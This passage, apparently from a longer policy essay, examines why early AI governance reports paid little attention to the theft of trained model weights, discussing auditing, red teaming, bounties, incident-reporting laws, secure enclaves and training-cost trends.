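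His agenda also contains a more formal argument for openness, which comes from game theory. Suppose laboratories A and B can each either test their systems carefully or rush, with these results (A's payoff first):

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A rushes** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A does better by rushing whatever B does, because 0 is better than −1 and −2 is better than −3. The same is true for B, so both rush and get −2, although both would prefer −1.

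Now suppose each laboratory hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code. Both laboratories submit the same program, which tests if the other program is identical to it and rushes otherwise. Both programs then test, and each laboratory gets −1. If A switches to a different program, B's program rushes and A gets −2 at best, so neither laboratory gains by cheating. Clifton credits this result to Moshe Tennenholtz, who published it in 2004.

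Real laboratories are not short programs, and a laboratory might show its rivals one program and run another. Transparency can also backfire, because it makes some threats more effective, as well as some promises. Clifton gives the example of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can force the other to give way, but only if the other driver sees it.

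In a paragraph inspired by Brundage's thinking, Zabel and Muehlhauser mention cryptographic methods that could let an AI project demonstrate important facts about itself, such as how it uses its computing power. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These methods would make agreements between rivals easier to check without giving secrets to inspectors.

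Most arguments against closing research are about secrecy over methods and results, and have little to do with guarding weights. A laboratory can publish its safety research, let outsiders test its model over a network and tell its rivals how much computing power it uses, while keeping the weights on well-protected servers. Some outside researchers would lose out, because they need the weights to study how a model works internally and might have to do that work on the laboratory's own machines. But a rival government has much less reason to panic if a laboratory secures its weights than if it stops publishing.

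## What did the 2020 verifiable-claims report recommend on security?

Dafoe feared that AI developers in a close race would neglect safety. They could promise each other not to, but such a promise is worth little if nobody can tell whether a rival is keeping it. Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem in the verifiable-claims report of April 2020. Users, regulators and academics can't easily tell whether developers keep their promises either. Page 1 gives the example of a person who wants an AI system to translate sensitive documents but has only the provider's word that they will stay private.

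### Promises that outsiders can't check

More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then (p. 8), and critics who doubted that companies followed them spoke of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues use the example of air travel (p. 4), where passengers trust an aircraft because of laws, technical norms and safety institutions, not because its maker advertises safety.

A verifiable claim has to be more precise than "We take security seriously". "Only twelve employees can read our model's weights" would qualify, because someone with the access records could check it. One of the six sample claims in an appendix is that "the cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" (p. 64). Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries support such claims with a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence (p. 65). They split a big claim into smaller ones, gather evidence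 for each, and explain why the evidence is enough. For a model on rented servers, the result might look like this:

- **Main claim:** no outsider can copy the weights.
- **Smaller claim:** only twelve employees have the keys. The evidence is the provider's access records.
- **Smaller claim:** an intruder who takes over an employee's laptop still can't reach the weights. The evidence is that a red team tried for a month and failed.
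- **Argument:** there is no other way in.

The argument is the weakest part, because attackers may have a way in that nobody has considered. The report has no worked example about model weights, but the method suits them well.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge on page 39 that their recommendations can achieve only so much, because narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about most. They add that verifiable claims may still go unchecked, and that the people a false claim harms may lack the power to do anything about it.

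### The ten mechanisms

The report recommends ten "mechanisms" (p. 3), in three groups:

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find problems |
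| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should reveal more about what goes wrong |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should help set record-keeping rules for safety-critical AI |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models reach their answers |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools that protect data |
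| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should add security features to AI chips or agree on best practices |
| Hardware | Precise compute measurement | At least one laboratory should measure a project's computing power in detail |
| Hardware | Computing for academics | Governments should pay for much more of it |

Unlike most of the cybersecurity practices on the 2018 list, all ten entries are recommendations that specify who should act. Some are still very modest, such as the one on auditing, which recommends only research.

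Auditing, red teaming, bounties, incident sharing and secure hardware all have close counterparts in computer security. The report points out on page 36 that measuring computing power could also help inspectors. If a company's chips can do 100 units of work in a year and its declared projects account for 60, an inspector can ask about the other 40.

### Auditors

Outsiders can't see how a company develops its AI. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers need some secrecy to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that people could misuse (p. 11). But developers can also use these needs as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor with "privileged and secured access" could examine the private material and report whether the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate.

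The auditor might be a regulator with the power to punish, a group of government agencies or a private firm. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results. The recommendation is rather weak: "a coalition of stakeholders should create a task force" to look into how to conduct and pay for audits (p. 12). A stronger one would have been hard to make because nobody had established methods for auditing AI, it was unclear who would pay, and a licence for auditors might not work in a field with so many techniques and uses.

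Illinois will soon require annual independent audits of "large frontier developers", which are big companies that build the most advanced AI models. The state's governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first law in the United States to require such audits. Each developer must also publish a framework that covers cybersecurity, among other subjects, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results.

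Latham & Watkins describes these as compliance audits, so the auditors will presumably check whether a company does what its framework promises. That is very close to the 2020 report's idea of verifying claims, but a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

It is less clear who will do the audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to operate like financial accounting firms. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. The objection is strong, because methods, training and funding were all on the 2020 list of unsolved problems. A legal duty should take care of the funding, since companies will have to pay for the audits they need, but it doesn't establish what auditors should look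 for.

### Red teams

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues partly answered questions about red teaming that the Malicious Use report had left open, such as who should run the exercises. They said a developer with enough money should have its own team, because AI systems differ so much (p. 14). Professionals from several organisations could also form a community around a narrow subject and pool what they learn, which would give small companies a better red team than they could afford alone.

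"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that organisations "run red teaming exercises to explore risks associated with systems they develop" (p. 15) and share their methods and tools. The concern is that developers often fail to foresee how a system will go wrong or how someone will abuse it. Outsiders may find it easier to think like an attacker.

Brundage and colleagues worried that the community could give everyone a false sense of security if all its members worked in the same way. They also noted that companies in very competitive fields, such as self-driving cars, could learn a lot from each other but have a lot they want to keep secret. American competition law is another worry, because the courts don't accept safety as a reason to restrict competition. In a case described on page 70, a society of engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected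 the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the law. Rivals may still cooperate if they follow the right procedures. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a short update in *Science* by twelve of the original authors, suggested that an independent third party could run the exercises.

Red teaming has since become routine at the large developers. OpenAI, for example, recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. But the developer usually picks the testers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) took up the idea of a red-team community and warned that a company choosing its own testers could control the evaluation or leave out important kinds of expertise.

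The term has also become narrower. The definition on page 14, like the one from 2018, is broad enough to cover an attempt to copy the weights, but the recommendation mentions only the risks of the systems themselves. AI companies now mostly use the phrase for attempts to make a model give harmful answers, such as instructions for making weapons. Those tests don't show whether a thief could copy the model. Many companies also pay people to attack their networks, but this is ordinary security work that banks do too, and the 2020 report had little influence on it.

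### Bounties for bias and safety

Brundage and colleagues raised bounties only as a question in 2018, but the 2020 report recommended that "AI developers should pilot bias and safety bounties for AI systems" (p. 17). It also listed practical matters to settle, such as how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions and when to disclose the results.

The purpose of the bounties had also changed. The 2018 questions were about exploits, which are flaws that an attacker can use. The 2020 bounties would reward people for finding unsafe behaviour and bias, such as a system that treats patients of one race worse than others. The report adds that bounties for security and privacy "could also be explored" (p. 16). The pilot would therefore not have covered ways to copy a model off its developer's server.

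This choice was sensible because software companies had already paid many millions of dollars to people who reported security flaws. An ordinary bug bounty might well cover a badly protected server, but nobody had a comparable scheme for bias. Journalists, academics and campaigners had found many of the known cases of bias, often without any help from the company, and they had no formal way to report them.

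The report also partly addresses the problem that many AI flaws have no complete fix. On page 17, Brundage and colleagues argue that a company might pay to be told about a flaw it can't repair, because it can still warn its users. Such a warning helps a hospital that needs to know when to distrust a diagnosis, but it doesn't help much against the altered stop sign, since a driver can do little with it.

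The report acknowledges several limits to bounties. There may be too few bounty hunters to find every fault, and some faults are hard to find even with a reward on offer. A badly designed scheme can also attract unhelpful work. If a company paid $500 for every photograph its software misjudged, it might get thousands of nearly identical photographs.

In an early pilot in July 2021, Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could find biases in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. OpenAI's bounty scheme of April 2023 instead paid for ordinary security flaws in its products and excluded harmful answers from its models. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects at once. Paying for safety problems has caught on to some extent, but bias bounties seem to have stayed rare.

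*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that bounties have an advantage over red teams because the company doesn't vet the participants in advance. Participants can also work over a network, so the company doesn't have to share its weights.

### From sharing incidents to reporting them

A company that admits a failure gets bad publicity, while everyone else learns from the failure. Suppose an admission harms the company by 5 units and benefits each of ten competitors by 1. The competitors gain 10 in total, which is more than the company loses, but the company is still worse off for speaking up.

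Brundage and colleagues recommend that "AI developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels" (p. 20). To make this easier, they propose that a trusted third party collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. Another organisation could run a protected database that researchers could search for patterns. The Partnership on AI had already started an AI Incident Database, which volunteers and contractors filled with publicly known cases. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the incidents a company shares don't show how many others it has kept quiet about.

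Three American states have since made it compulsory to report the worst incidents.

| State and law | Deadline for reports | Compulsory annual audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | Yes, from 2028 |

The California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the New York deadlines from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the Illinois deadlines from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

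These duties solve the incentive problem better than anonymity would, because a company no longer gains by staying silent if the state finds out. However, the reports go to state officials, while the 2020 proposal was meant to help other developers. A rival whose model has the same fault may not hear about it in time.

The laws also cover a much narrower range of incidents. The 2020 report defines an incident as any undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm (p. 19), which includes near misses. California's law covers "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the term means harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes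 the Illinois definitions as very similar.

Neither approach deals well with a stolen model. The 2020 definition would not count the theft itself as an incident, because the company's own copy would still behave normally. California's clause on stolen weights would not require a company to report a theft until the stolen copy hurt somebody, though an earlier warning would be far more useful.

### How a secure enclave works

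The report deals with theft most directly in its section on secure hardware (pp. 33–34), which starts from the premise that "hardware security features can provide strong assurances against theft of data and models". The main feature it discusses is the secure enclave.

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, so an administrator, or an intruder who gains the same powers, can copy whatever a program is working on. A processor with an enclave sets aside a protected area, keeps its contents encrypted in memory, and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading them. Someone who takes over the machine can still shut down a program running in the enclave but can't see what it is doing.

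That is good for the owner of the data, but the owner may be far away and unable to inspect the chip. Remote attestation (p. 32) is a way for the chip to prove what it is running. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI service on a rented server. In a typical design, the exchange goes like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key, *k*, inside the chip and publishes what others need to check signatures made with it.
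2. The enclave loads the service's program, and the chip computes a fingerprint, *m = H(program)*. Changing one character of the program gives a completely different *m*.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, *r*.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint, the random number and the enclave's public encryption key, *e*. The result is *σ = Signₖ(m, r, e)*.
5. The hospital checks the signature. It also checks that *r* is the number it just sent, which rules out a recording of an old exchange, and that *m* matches a program it has approved.
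6. The hospital encrypts the records with *e*, so that only this enclave can read them.

An AI developer that rents servers can send its model's weights to them in the same way that the hospital sends patient records. The cloud company's staff could then run the model for customers but not copy it.

The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it can be trusted. The attestation would still be valid if the approved program posted every record on a public website. Someone has to read the code, which is one reason Google made Project Oak, the report's most detailed example, open source (pp. 74–75). In Oak, each piece of data comes with a policy on its use, and an enclave passes the data on only after checking that the receiving enclave will obey the policy. But chips can't verify compliance with some policies, such as a rule against commercial use.

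Enclaves also depend on the chip working as its designers assumed. The report cites research that broke those assumptions, including an attack that extracted keys from Intel's enclaves. Its authors still thought an attacker would need "relatively extreme measures".

### Why AI chips had no enclaves

In 2020, enclaves were available on general-purpose processors, which are too slow to train the largest models. Developers train those models on accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly. Researchers had built experimental enclaves on graphics processors, but not on chips designed specifically for machine learning, such as Google's TPUs.

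The main obstacle to adding security features to AI chips was cost. The features have to fit a chip's layout, so engineers would have to redo the work for each new design, and AI chips had short lives and small production runs. If the work costs $20 million, it adds $2 to each chip in a run of ten million, but $400 in a run of 50,000. Many makers of AI chips were also much smaller than Intel or Nvidia. An enclave might not suit some chips at all, and engineers would then need to invent something else.

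Speed was less of a problem, at least on a small scale. The report cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small image-recognition network inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes without the enclave, and the final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. This is encouraging, but the network was far smaller than the models most worth stealing.

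### Preventing theft or proving a claim?

On page 34, Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies and universities jointly design security features for AI accelerators, or else agree on how best to use secure hardware in machine learning. The proposal is partly aimed at weight theft. They find it particularly promising that a chip might guarantee that a model will never leave it, which is stricter than the 2018 idea of a chip that lets a model be moved but not copied.

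But the report treats the guarantee mainly as something a developer could prove to others. It proposes combining the guarantee with remote attestation, and its summary on page 2 gives the purpose of secure hardware as "to increase the verifiability of privacy and security claims". Its example of what AI chips might need most is keeping people away from users' data. A company could follow the recommendation in full by protecting its customers' photographs, even if it kept its model weights on an ordinary server.

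A company that only wants to prevent theft can limit access and watch for large transfers without saying anything in public or convincing outsiders that it is secure. The report's ten recommendations don't include these measures because the report is about claims that outsiders can check, so it would be unfair to call the omission an oversight in the security section alone.

The section on privacy (pp. 28–30) has a similar slant. Brundage and colleagues point out that two popular techniques, training on users' own devices and adding noise to hide individuals, do not protect the model from theft. They offer encrypted computation as the solution, but mostly explain how it hides the data.

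### Secure AI chips since 2020

In their 2021 update, Avin and colleagues kept seven of the report's ten mechanisms and dropped the three that involved hardware. They still listed unauthorised access to a trained model as a privacy concern and again recommended software tools.

The economic obstacle on page 33 has since largely gone for the most widely used AI chips, because Nvidia sells enough of them to spread the cost. Nvidia announced its H100 accelerator in 2022 with support for confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs in enclaves on other people's machines. The protected area can now include a general-purpose processor and an accelerator, with encrypted traffic between them.

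The protection has known weaknesses. A program in an enclave can leak secrets through its timing or power use, and the software that controls the chip can have bugs. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to tap the connections to its memory, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors this way. Losing a key is worse than losing one customer's data, because a thief who has *k* can produce the signature in step 4 on an ordinary computer, and the hospital will send its records there, believing it is a genuine enclave.

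Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand such attacks. That may be acceptable to a hospital worried about curious administrators, but a developer worried about a foreign intelligence service should be less comfortable, because a bribed technician in a data centre is a realistic threat. An enclave also doesn't prevent model extraction, since the model's answers have to leave the enclave to be useful.

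### Inspecting a system that has to stay secret

Every mechanism that lets outsiders look inside a system also gives them a chance to copy or leak it. OpenAI faced this risk with the partners who studied GPT-2, and an auditor with access to a model's weights poses much the same risk.

The 2020 report's recommendations rely mostly on trusted intermediaries. An auditor sees the secrets but publishes only a verdict, and whoever collects incident reports removes the names. Brundage and colleagues also hope that cryptography could replace some of this trust, and suggest on page 29 that encrypted computation could let developers share sensitive models with auditors more safely. Avin and colleagues mention secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs.

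A simple version could work for incidents. Suppose companies A, B and C have had 4, 9 and 2 serious incidents, and want to publish the total without revealing their own figures. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 4 incidents | 17 | −20 | 7 |
| B's 9 incidents | −5 | 3 | 11 |
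| C's 2 incidents | 30 | −16 | −12 |
| Sum that each company publishes | 42 | −33 | 6 |

The published sums add up to the correct total, 15, and no company has seen another's figure. Two of the companies could still work out the third's figure by pooling what they know. More importantly, a company could start with a false number. Cryptography can keep the inputs secret, but an auditor still needs to see the records to check that the inputs are true.

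Lawmakers have stayed with older methods. California's law has companies publish their safety and security protocols in redacted form to protect their intellectual property, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Redaction is reasonable because a full description of a company's defences would help thieves, but readers can't tell whether a redacted passage describes a good defence or hides the lack of one. An auditor in Illinois may be able to tell, if the law's access rules cover the servers that store the weights, but that access would also make the auditor's notes and passwords worth stealing.

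## Why did the theft of trained models get so little attention?

AI governance researchers knew that AI models could be stolen. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues gave theft as one reason to care about cybersecurity. Dafoe thanks Luke Muehlhauser in the first footnote of his agenda, and ten months later Muehlhauser co-wrote the forum post about guarding AI projects. Ordinary businesses were warned too. In February 2019 the market-research firm Gartner told them to prepare for "data corruption, model theft, and adversarial samples", as Kumar, Nyström and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020).

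The three documents don't explain why they contain so little about theft, so every explanation involves some guesswork. Some guesses can still be tested because the documents differ in useful ways. An explanation that works for only one of them is probably not the main one.

### Did theft fall outside the scope?

Brundage and colleagues limited the Malicious Use report to technology plausible within five years. They also left out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent" (p. 11).

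These limits could explain why the report leaves out theft between rival developers, but not why it has no scenario in which a gang steals a model and uses it for fraud. Such a gang would fall within the scope on page 10, which includes anyone who compromises an AI system in order to harm someone else's security.

The five-year limit explains even less of this lack of attention, because the five years ran until February 2023. By then, OpenAI had spent more than two years selling access to GPT-3, a large language model whose weights it kept private, and the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked. The weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers, leaked a month later.

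Scope may explain why the Malicious Use report has nothing on theft between rivals, but it can't be the general explanation. Everything that report excluded was within the scope of Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe looks decades ahead, concentrates on extreme risks and devotes whole sections to races between developers, but he still didn't ask how a laboratory could stop someone from stealing its models.

### Was there little worth stealing?

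The theft of trained models may have got little attention because nobody bothers to steal what others publish. If so, theft should come up mainly in discussions of systems that companies kept to themselves, and it does. In the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues mention model extraction as an attack on "proprietary" systems (p. 26) and as a weakness of central access (p. 90). They mention the temptation to build on other people's trained models when they discuss big companies' data centres (p. 42).

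However, their evidence that others could quickly copy AI research, a sentence on page 17 about reproduction within days or weeks, covers only algorithms. Earlier in the same paragraph, they acknowledge that attackers may find the hardware costly. A team that can rebuild an algorithm in a week may be unable to afford the computers to train a model with it. In that case, the trained weights are worth stealing even if the algorithm is published.

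The explanation depends a lot on what training cost at the time. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training the models that used the most computing power, based on the price of chips, servers and electricity. For hardware, they counted only the value lost during the final training run, not the full purchase price. By this measure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, and costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

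Cottier and colleagues project this trend forwards from GPT-4 to predict a billion-dollar model by the start of 2027. The same calculation also works backwards. The cost *t* years before GPT-4 is roughly $40 million ÷ 2.4ᵗ, which gives the figures in the third column:

| Date | Publication or release | Cost of a leading model, on the trend | Cut in the yearly chance of theft that would pay for one specialist |
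|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Malicious Use report | $470,000 | 70 percentage points |
| August 2018 | Dafoe's agenda | $720,000 | 46 points |
| April 2020 | Verifiable-claims report | $3.1 million | 11 points |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | 0.8 points |

The last column shows how much a specialist hired to guard a laboratory's weights would have had to reduce the risk of theft to be worth the salary. It assumes that a theft costs the owner as much as training the model did, and that the specialist costs $330,000 a year, the typical pay that Cottier and colleagues use for AI research staff. In early 2018, the specialist would have had to turn a near-certain theft into an unlikely one. For GPT-4, cutting the risk by less than one percentage point would have been enough.

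These figures are rough, because individual models vary widely around the trend and the uncertainty in the growth rate alone puts the estimate for February 2018 anywhere between about $180,000 and $1.2 million. The figures also leave out failed experiments. With those included, a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. But no plausible correction makes the models of 2018 nearly as valuable as GPT-4. GPT-2, the most famous model withheld in those years, was cheap even for its time. Students copied it for about $50,000 in 2019, when the trend was around $1 million.

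The dates fit this explanation well, because all three documents came out before GPT-3, the first famous language model that was both expensive and closed. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, a month after the verifiable-claims report. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and outsiders could use it only over a network.

However, people could see that training costs were rising. In May 2018 Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Malicious Use report, and Danny Hernandez published an analysis at OpenAI which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. Dafoe's agenda, which was meant to look far ahead, came out three months later. The low value of models in 2018 was a good reason not to spend much on protecting them that year, but a weak reason to leave theft out of a list of questions about the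 coming decades.

### What companies feared

Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations that used machine learning to learn how they ranked theft, among other threats, and published the results in February 2020. They questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, though in some small organisations these were the same person. Most of the organisations were in fields where security matters a lot, such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and eighteen had more than 1,000 employees.

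They went through a list of attacks on machine learning and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most:

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model (model inversion) | 4 |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whose records were in the training data (membership inference) | 3 |
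| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, but there were only 28 organisations, so there is a small mistake somewhere. Even so, model stealing came second, and organisations chose it three times as often as adversarial examples. The Malicious Use report has almost the opposite emphasis, and brings up adversarial examples under red teaming, verification, disclosure and security tools. One reason for the difference may be that the organisations had no cars or drones that could misread an altered stop sign.

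These results suggest that models had value worth protecting. A large retailer told the interviewers that it ran a "proprietary algorithm" and would worry if someone could reverse engineer it. But the term "reverse engineer" suggests that people were thinking of extraction through queries, not an intruder copying the weights. The interviews therefore don't show how much companies feared weight theft.

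The findings of Kumar and colleagues also do not show what AI laboratories thought, because the study included no start-ups and only two of its organisations built machine-learning systems from scratch. A retailer's model might be very valuable to a competing retailer but useless to anyone planning an attack. Its theft would be a commercial problem that governance researchers could reasonably leave to the retailer.

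### Could the owners look after themselves?

On page 60 of the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues predict that research laboratories and technology start-ups will adopt some defences as soon as these become "technically feasible and cost-effective". They worry more about those who can't easily defend themselves, such as individuals, small businesses and poor states. They are discussing defences in general and don't mention stolen models, but this view could explain why they recommended nothing to protect models, since a company that has paid for a model already has a reason to secure it.

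The owner of a stolen model doesn't bear all of the harm. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $5 million in lost business and cost other people $100 million in fraud. For $2 million, the owner could cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. This would save the owner only 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million on average, so a company that cares only about profit won't pay. The same measure would save 0.2 × $105 million = $21 million on average if everyone's losses are counted.

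Brundage and colleagues explain on page 61 that the victims of data breaches usually can't improve the defences that failed, and that regulation may be needed to correct the incentives. They didn't apply this argument to AI models.

The interviews also cast doubt on companies' willingness to protect themselves. All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from companies like Google and Facebook was already secure against such attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study, in which Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and found little awareness of these threats because practitioners' first priority was making the product work.

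### Which thieves did the authors have in mind?

Page 59 of the Malicious Use report suggests two other explanations. Brundage and colleagues expect well-resourced spies to obtain restricted code, and they then discuss what could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Perhaps they neglected theft because they were concentrating on weaker attackers, or because they thought nobody could stop the strongest ones.

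A focus on weaker attackers would explain why the reports say so little about intelligence services, but not why they say so little about theft, because a careless laboratory is also vulnerable to ordinary criminals and its own employees. Basic protection for weights works best against weak attackers, so someone who worries mainly about them should be especially keen on it. The explanation also fails for Dafoe, who writes mainly about powerful states and leading developers.

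The idea that people thought state spies would always succeed has some support in the text. It also fits the vote at the Oxford workshop, which was partly about which measures looked tractable. Anyone who believed this would presumably have voted for something else. The organisers didn't publish the votes, so there is no way to check.

But Brundage and colleagues were not fatalistic about security in general. They describe cyber risks as "difficult to avert entirely, but not impossible to mitigate" (page 34), and they would be unlikely to propose a chip that prevents copying (page 85) if they had given up on stopping thieves. Page 59 is better read as a sign that they hadn't thought much about the middle ground, where a laboratory can't stop every spy but can make spying slower and more expensive.

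### Who was in the room?

Many participants in the Oxford workshop were philosophers, policy researchers and AI scientists. If this is why theft got little attention, a workshop with more network security professionals should have produced a report that gave it more.

The participants' backgrounds may partly explain why the theft of trained models got so little attention. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, the two authors from the security company Endgame, aren't on the Malicious Use report's list of participants, so the people with the most practical experience of stopping intruders probably missed the discussions and the vote. The practices that got the most space were those that researchers could study and publish papers about.

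The list does include some very good security people. Besides Ross Anderson, it names Ben Laurie of DeepMind, who had worked for years on OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist who studied conflict between states in cyberspace. Brundage and Avin also sent a draft to all the participants and to other experts (p. 76). Any of them could have suggested a section on stolen models, and perhaps someone did.

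Brundage and colleagues give this explanation themselves in the verifiable-claims report, at least for their choice of mechanisms. They write in section 1.3 that they paid particular attention to mechanisms in which they had expertise and for which the 2019 workshop had found useful next steps. They also write, in the section on red teaming, that few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, what the attackers would want and how they would get it. That exercise puts model weights at the top of the list of things to protect.

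Expertise can't be the whole story in 2020 either, because the authors knew enough about hardware to discuss theft there in some detail.

### Did they want to avoid encouraging secrecy?

A researcher who values openness may hesitate to tell laboratories to restrict access to their work. In the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues stress the "clear and well-recognized reasons to favor openness" (p. 54). They compare AI with cryptography (p. 79), which governments had tried to restrict through export controls, with poor results. They think officials might try similar controls on AI, and warn that this "may well be a path we should avoid". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is named on the report's cover, had fought those export controls in court in the 1990s.

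Some authors also worried about rivalry between countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on both the 2018 and 2020 reports, had just written a paper with Stephen Cave on the dangers of talking about an AI race, and Dafoe cites it on page 45. Someone with that concern might avoid writing about foreign spies in AI laboratories.

The authors say they are reluctant about secrecy, but nobody says that this kept theft out of the reports. Dafoe's agenda is again the best evidence against that explanation. Dafoe wrote that leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, that China might be extracting Western know-how and that states might take control of AI research. A question about guarding weights would have been mild by comparison. The Malicious Use report also proposes restrictions on publication as a research topic, and such restrictions threaten openness much more than better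 server security does.

### What had changed by 2024

Weight theft later became a subject in its own right, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is entirely about preventing it. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, sorts attackers into classes from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, and estimates how feasible each attack is for each class. It then defines five levels of security that a laboratory can use to decide which thieves it wants to keep out, a middle ground missing from page 59 of the Malicious Use report. In August 2024, Rodriguez and Harris published *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a long 80,000 Hours interview with another co-author.

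This rise in attention gives a further test. An explanation based on something that hadn't changed by 2024 can't easily account for it.

| Explanation | Stated by the authors or inferred? | What had changed by 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | They state the limits, but the link to theft is inferred | Nothing relevant, since authors can choose their scope |
| Openness and quick reproduction | They state that AI spread easily, but the link is inferred | Several leading companies kept their best weights private |
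| Modest value or danger | Inferred | Training cost far more, and experts expected more dangerous models |
| Owners would protect themselves | They state it for defences in general, but the link is inferred | Owners had much more to lose |
| Focus on weaker attackers | Stated for access to AI code | RAND covered every class of attacker |
| States would succeed anyway | Partly stated | States had not become easier to stop |
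| Few defenders took part | Stated in part for 2020, inferred for 2018 | Security specialists worked on the subject directly |
| Reluctance about secrecy or rivalry | They state the concern, but the link is inferred | Rivalry had grown, and so had attention to theft |

The test is evidence against fatalism and reluctance as explanations. Researchers wrote about theft even though states remained as hard to stop as ever and competition between the United States and China got worse. The test favours the explanation that there was little worth stealing. RAND describes the weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because so much money, data and computing goes into them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware alone for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy.

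Trained models became more valuable, more secret and more dangerous in people's expectations at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. By the end of 2021, costly closed models such as GPT-3 had existed for over a year, but that year's update to the verifiable-claims report still left out the proposal on secure hardware. The omission may have been for lack of space, but it suggests that high cost and closed weights were not enough to make theft a priority.

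The theft of trained models probably got so little attention because dangerous models seemed far off, which made theft seem less urgent. Sella Nevo of RAND later told VentureBeat, for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that the biggest concern was what models might soon be able to do. He thought it plausible that "within two years, these models will have significant national security importance", for example by helping people to make biological weapons. In 2018, by contrast, most AI researchers thought that anything so powerful was decades away. Dafoe reports a survey in which the typical expert gave only about a 10% chance of superhuman AI within ten years.

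Some of the early authors later changed their priorities, as did the rest of the field. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped found Anthropic in 2021, and in September 2023 the company published a safety policy that required stronger protection against theft for more capable models. The policy shows that they came to see theft as important, but it doesn't explain why they had written so little about it five years earlier.

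### What developers now have to do

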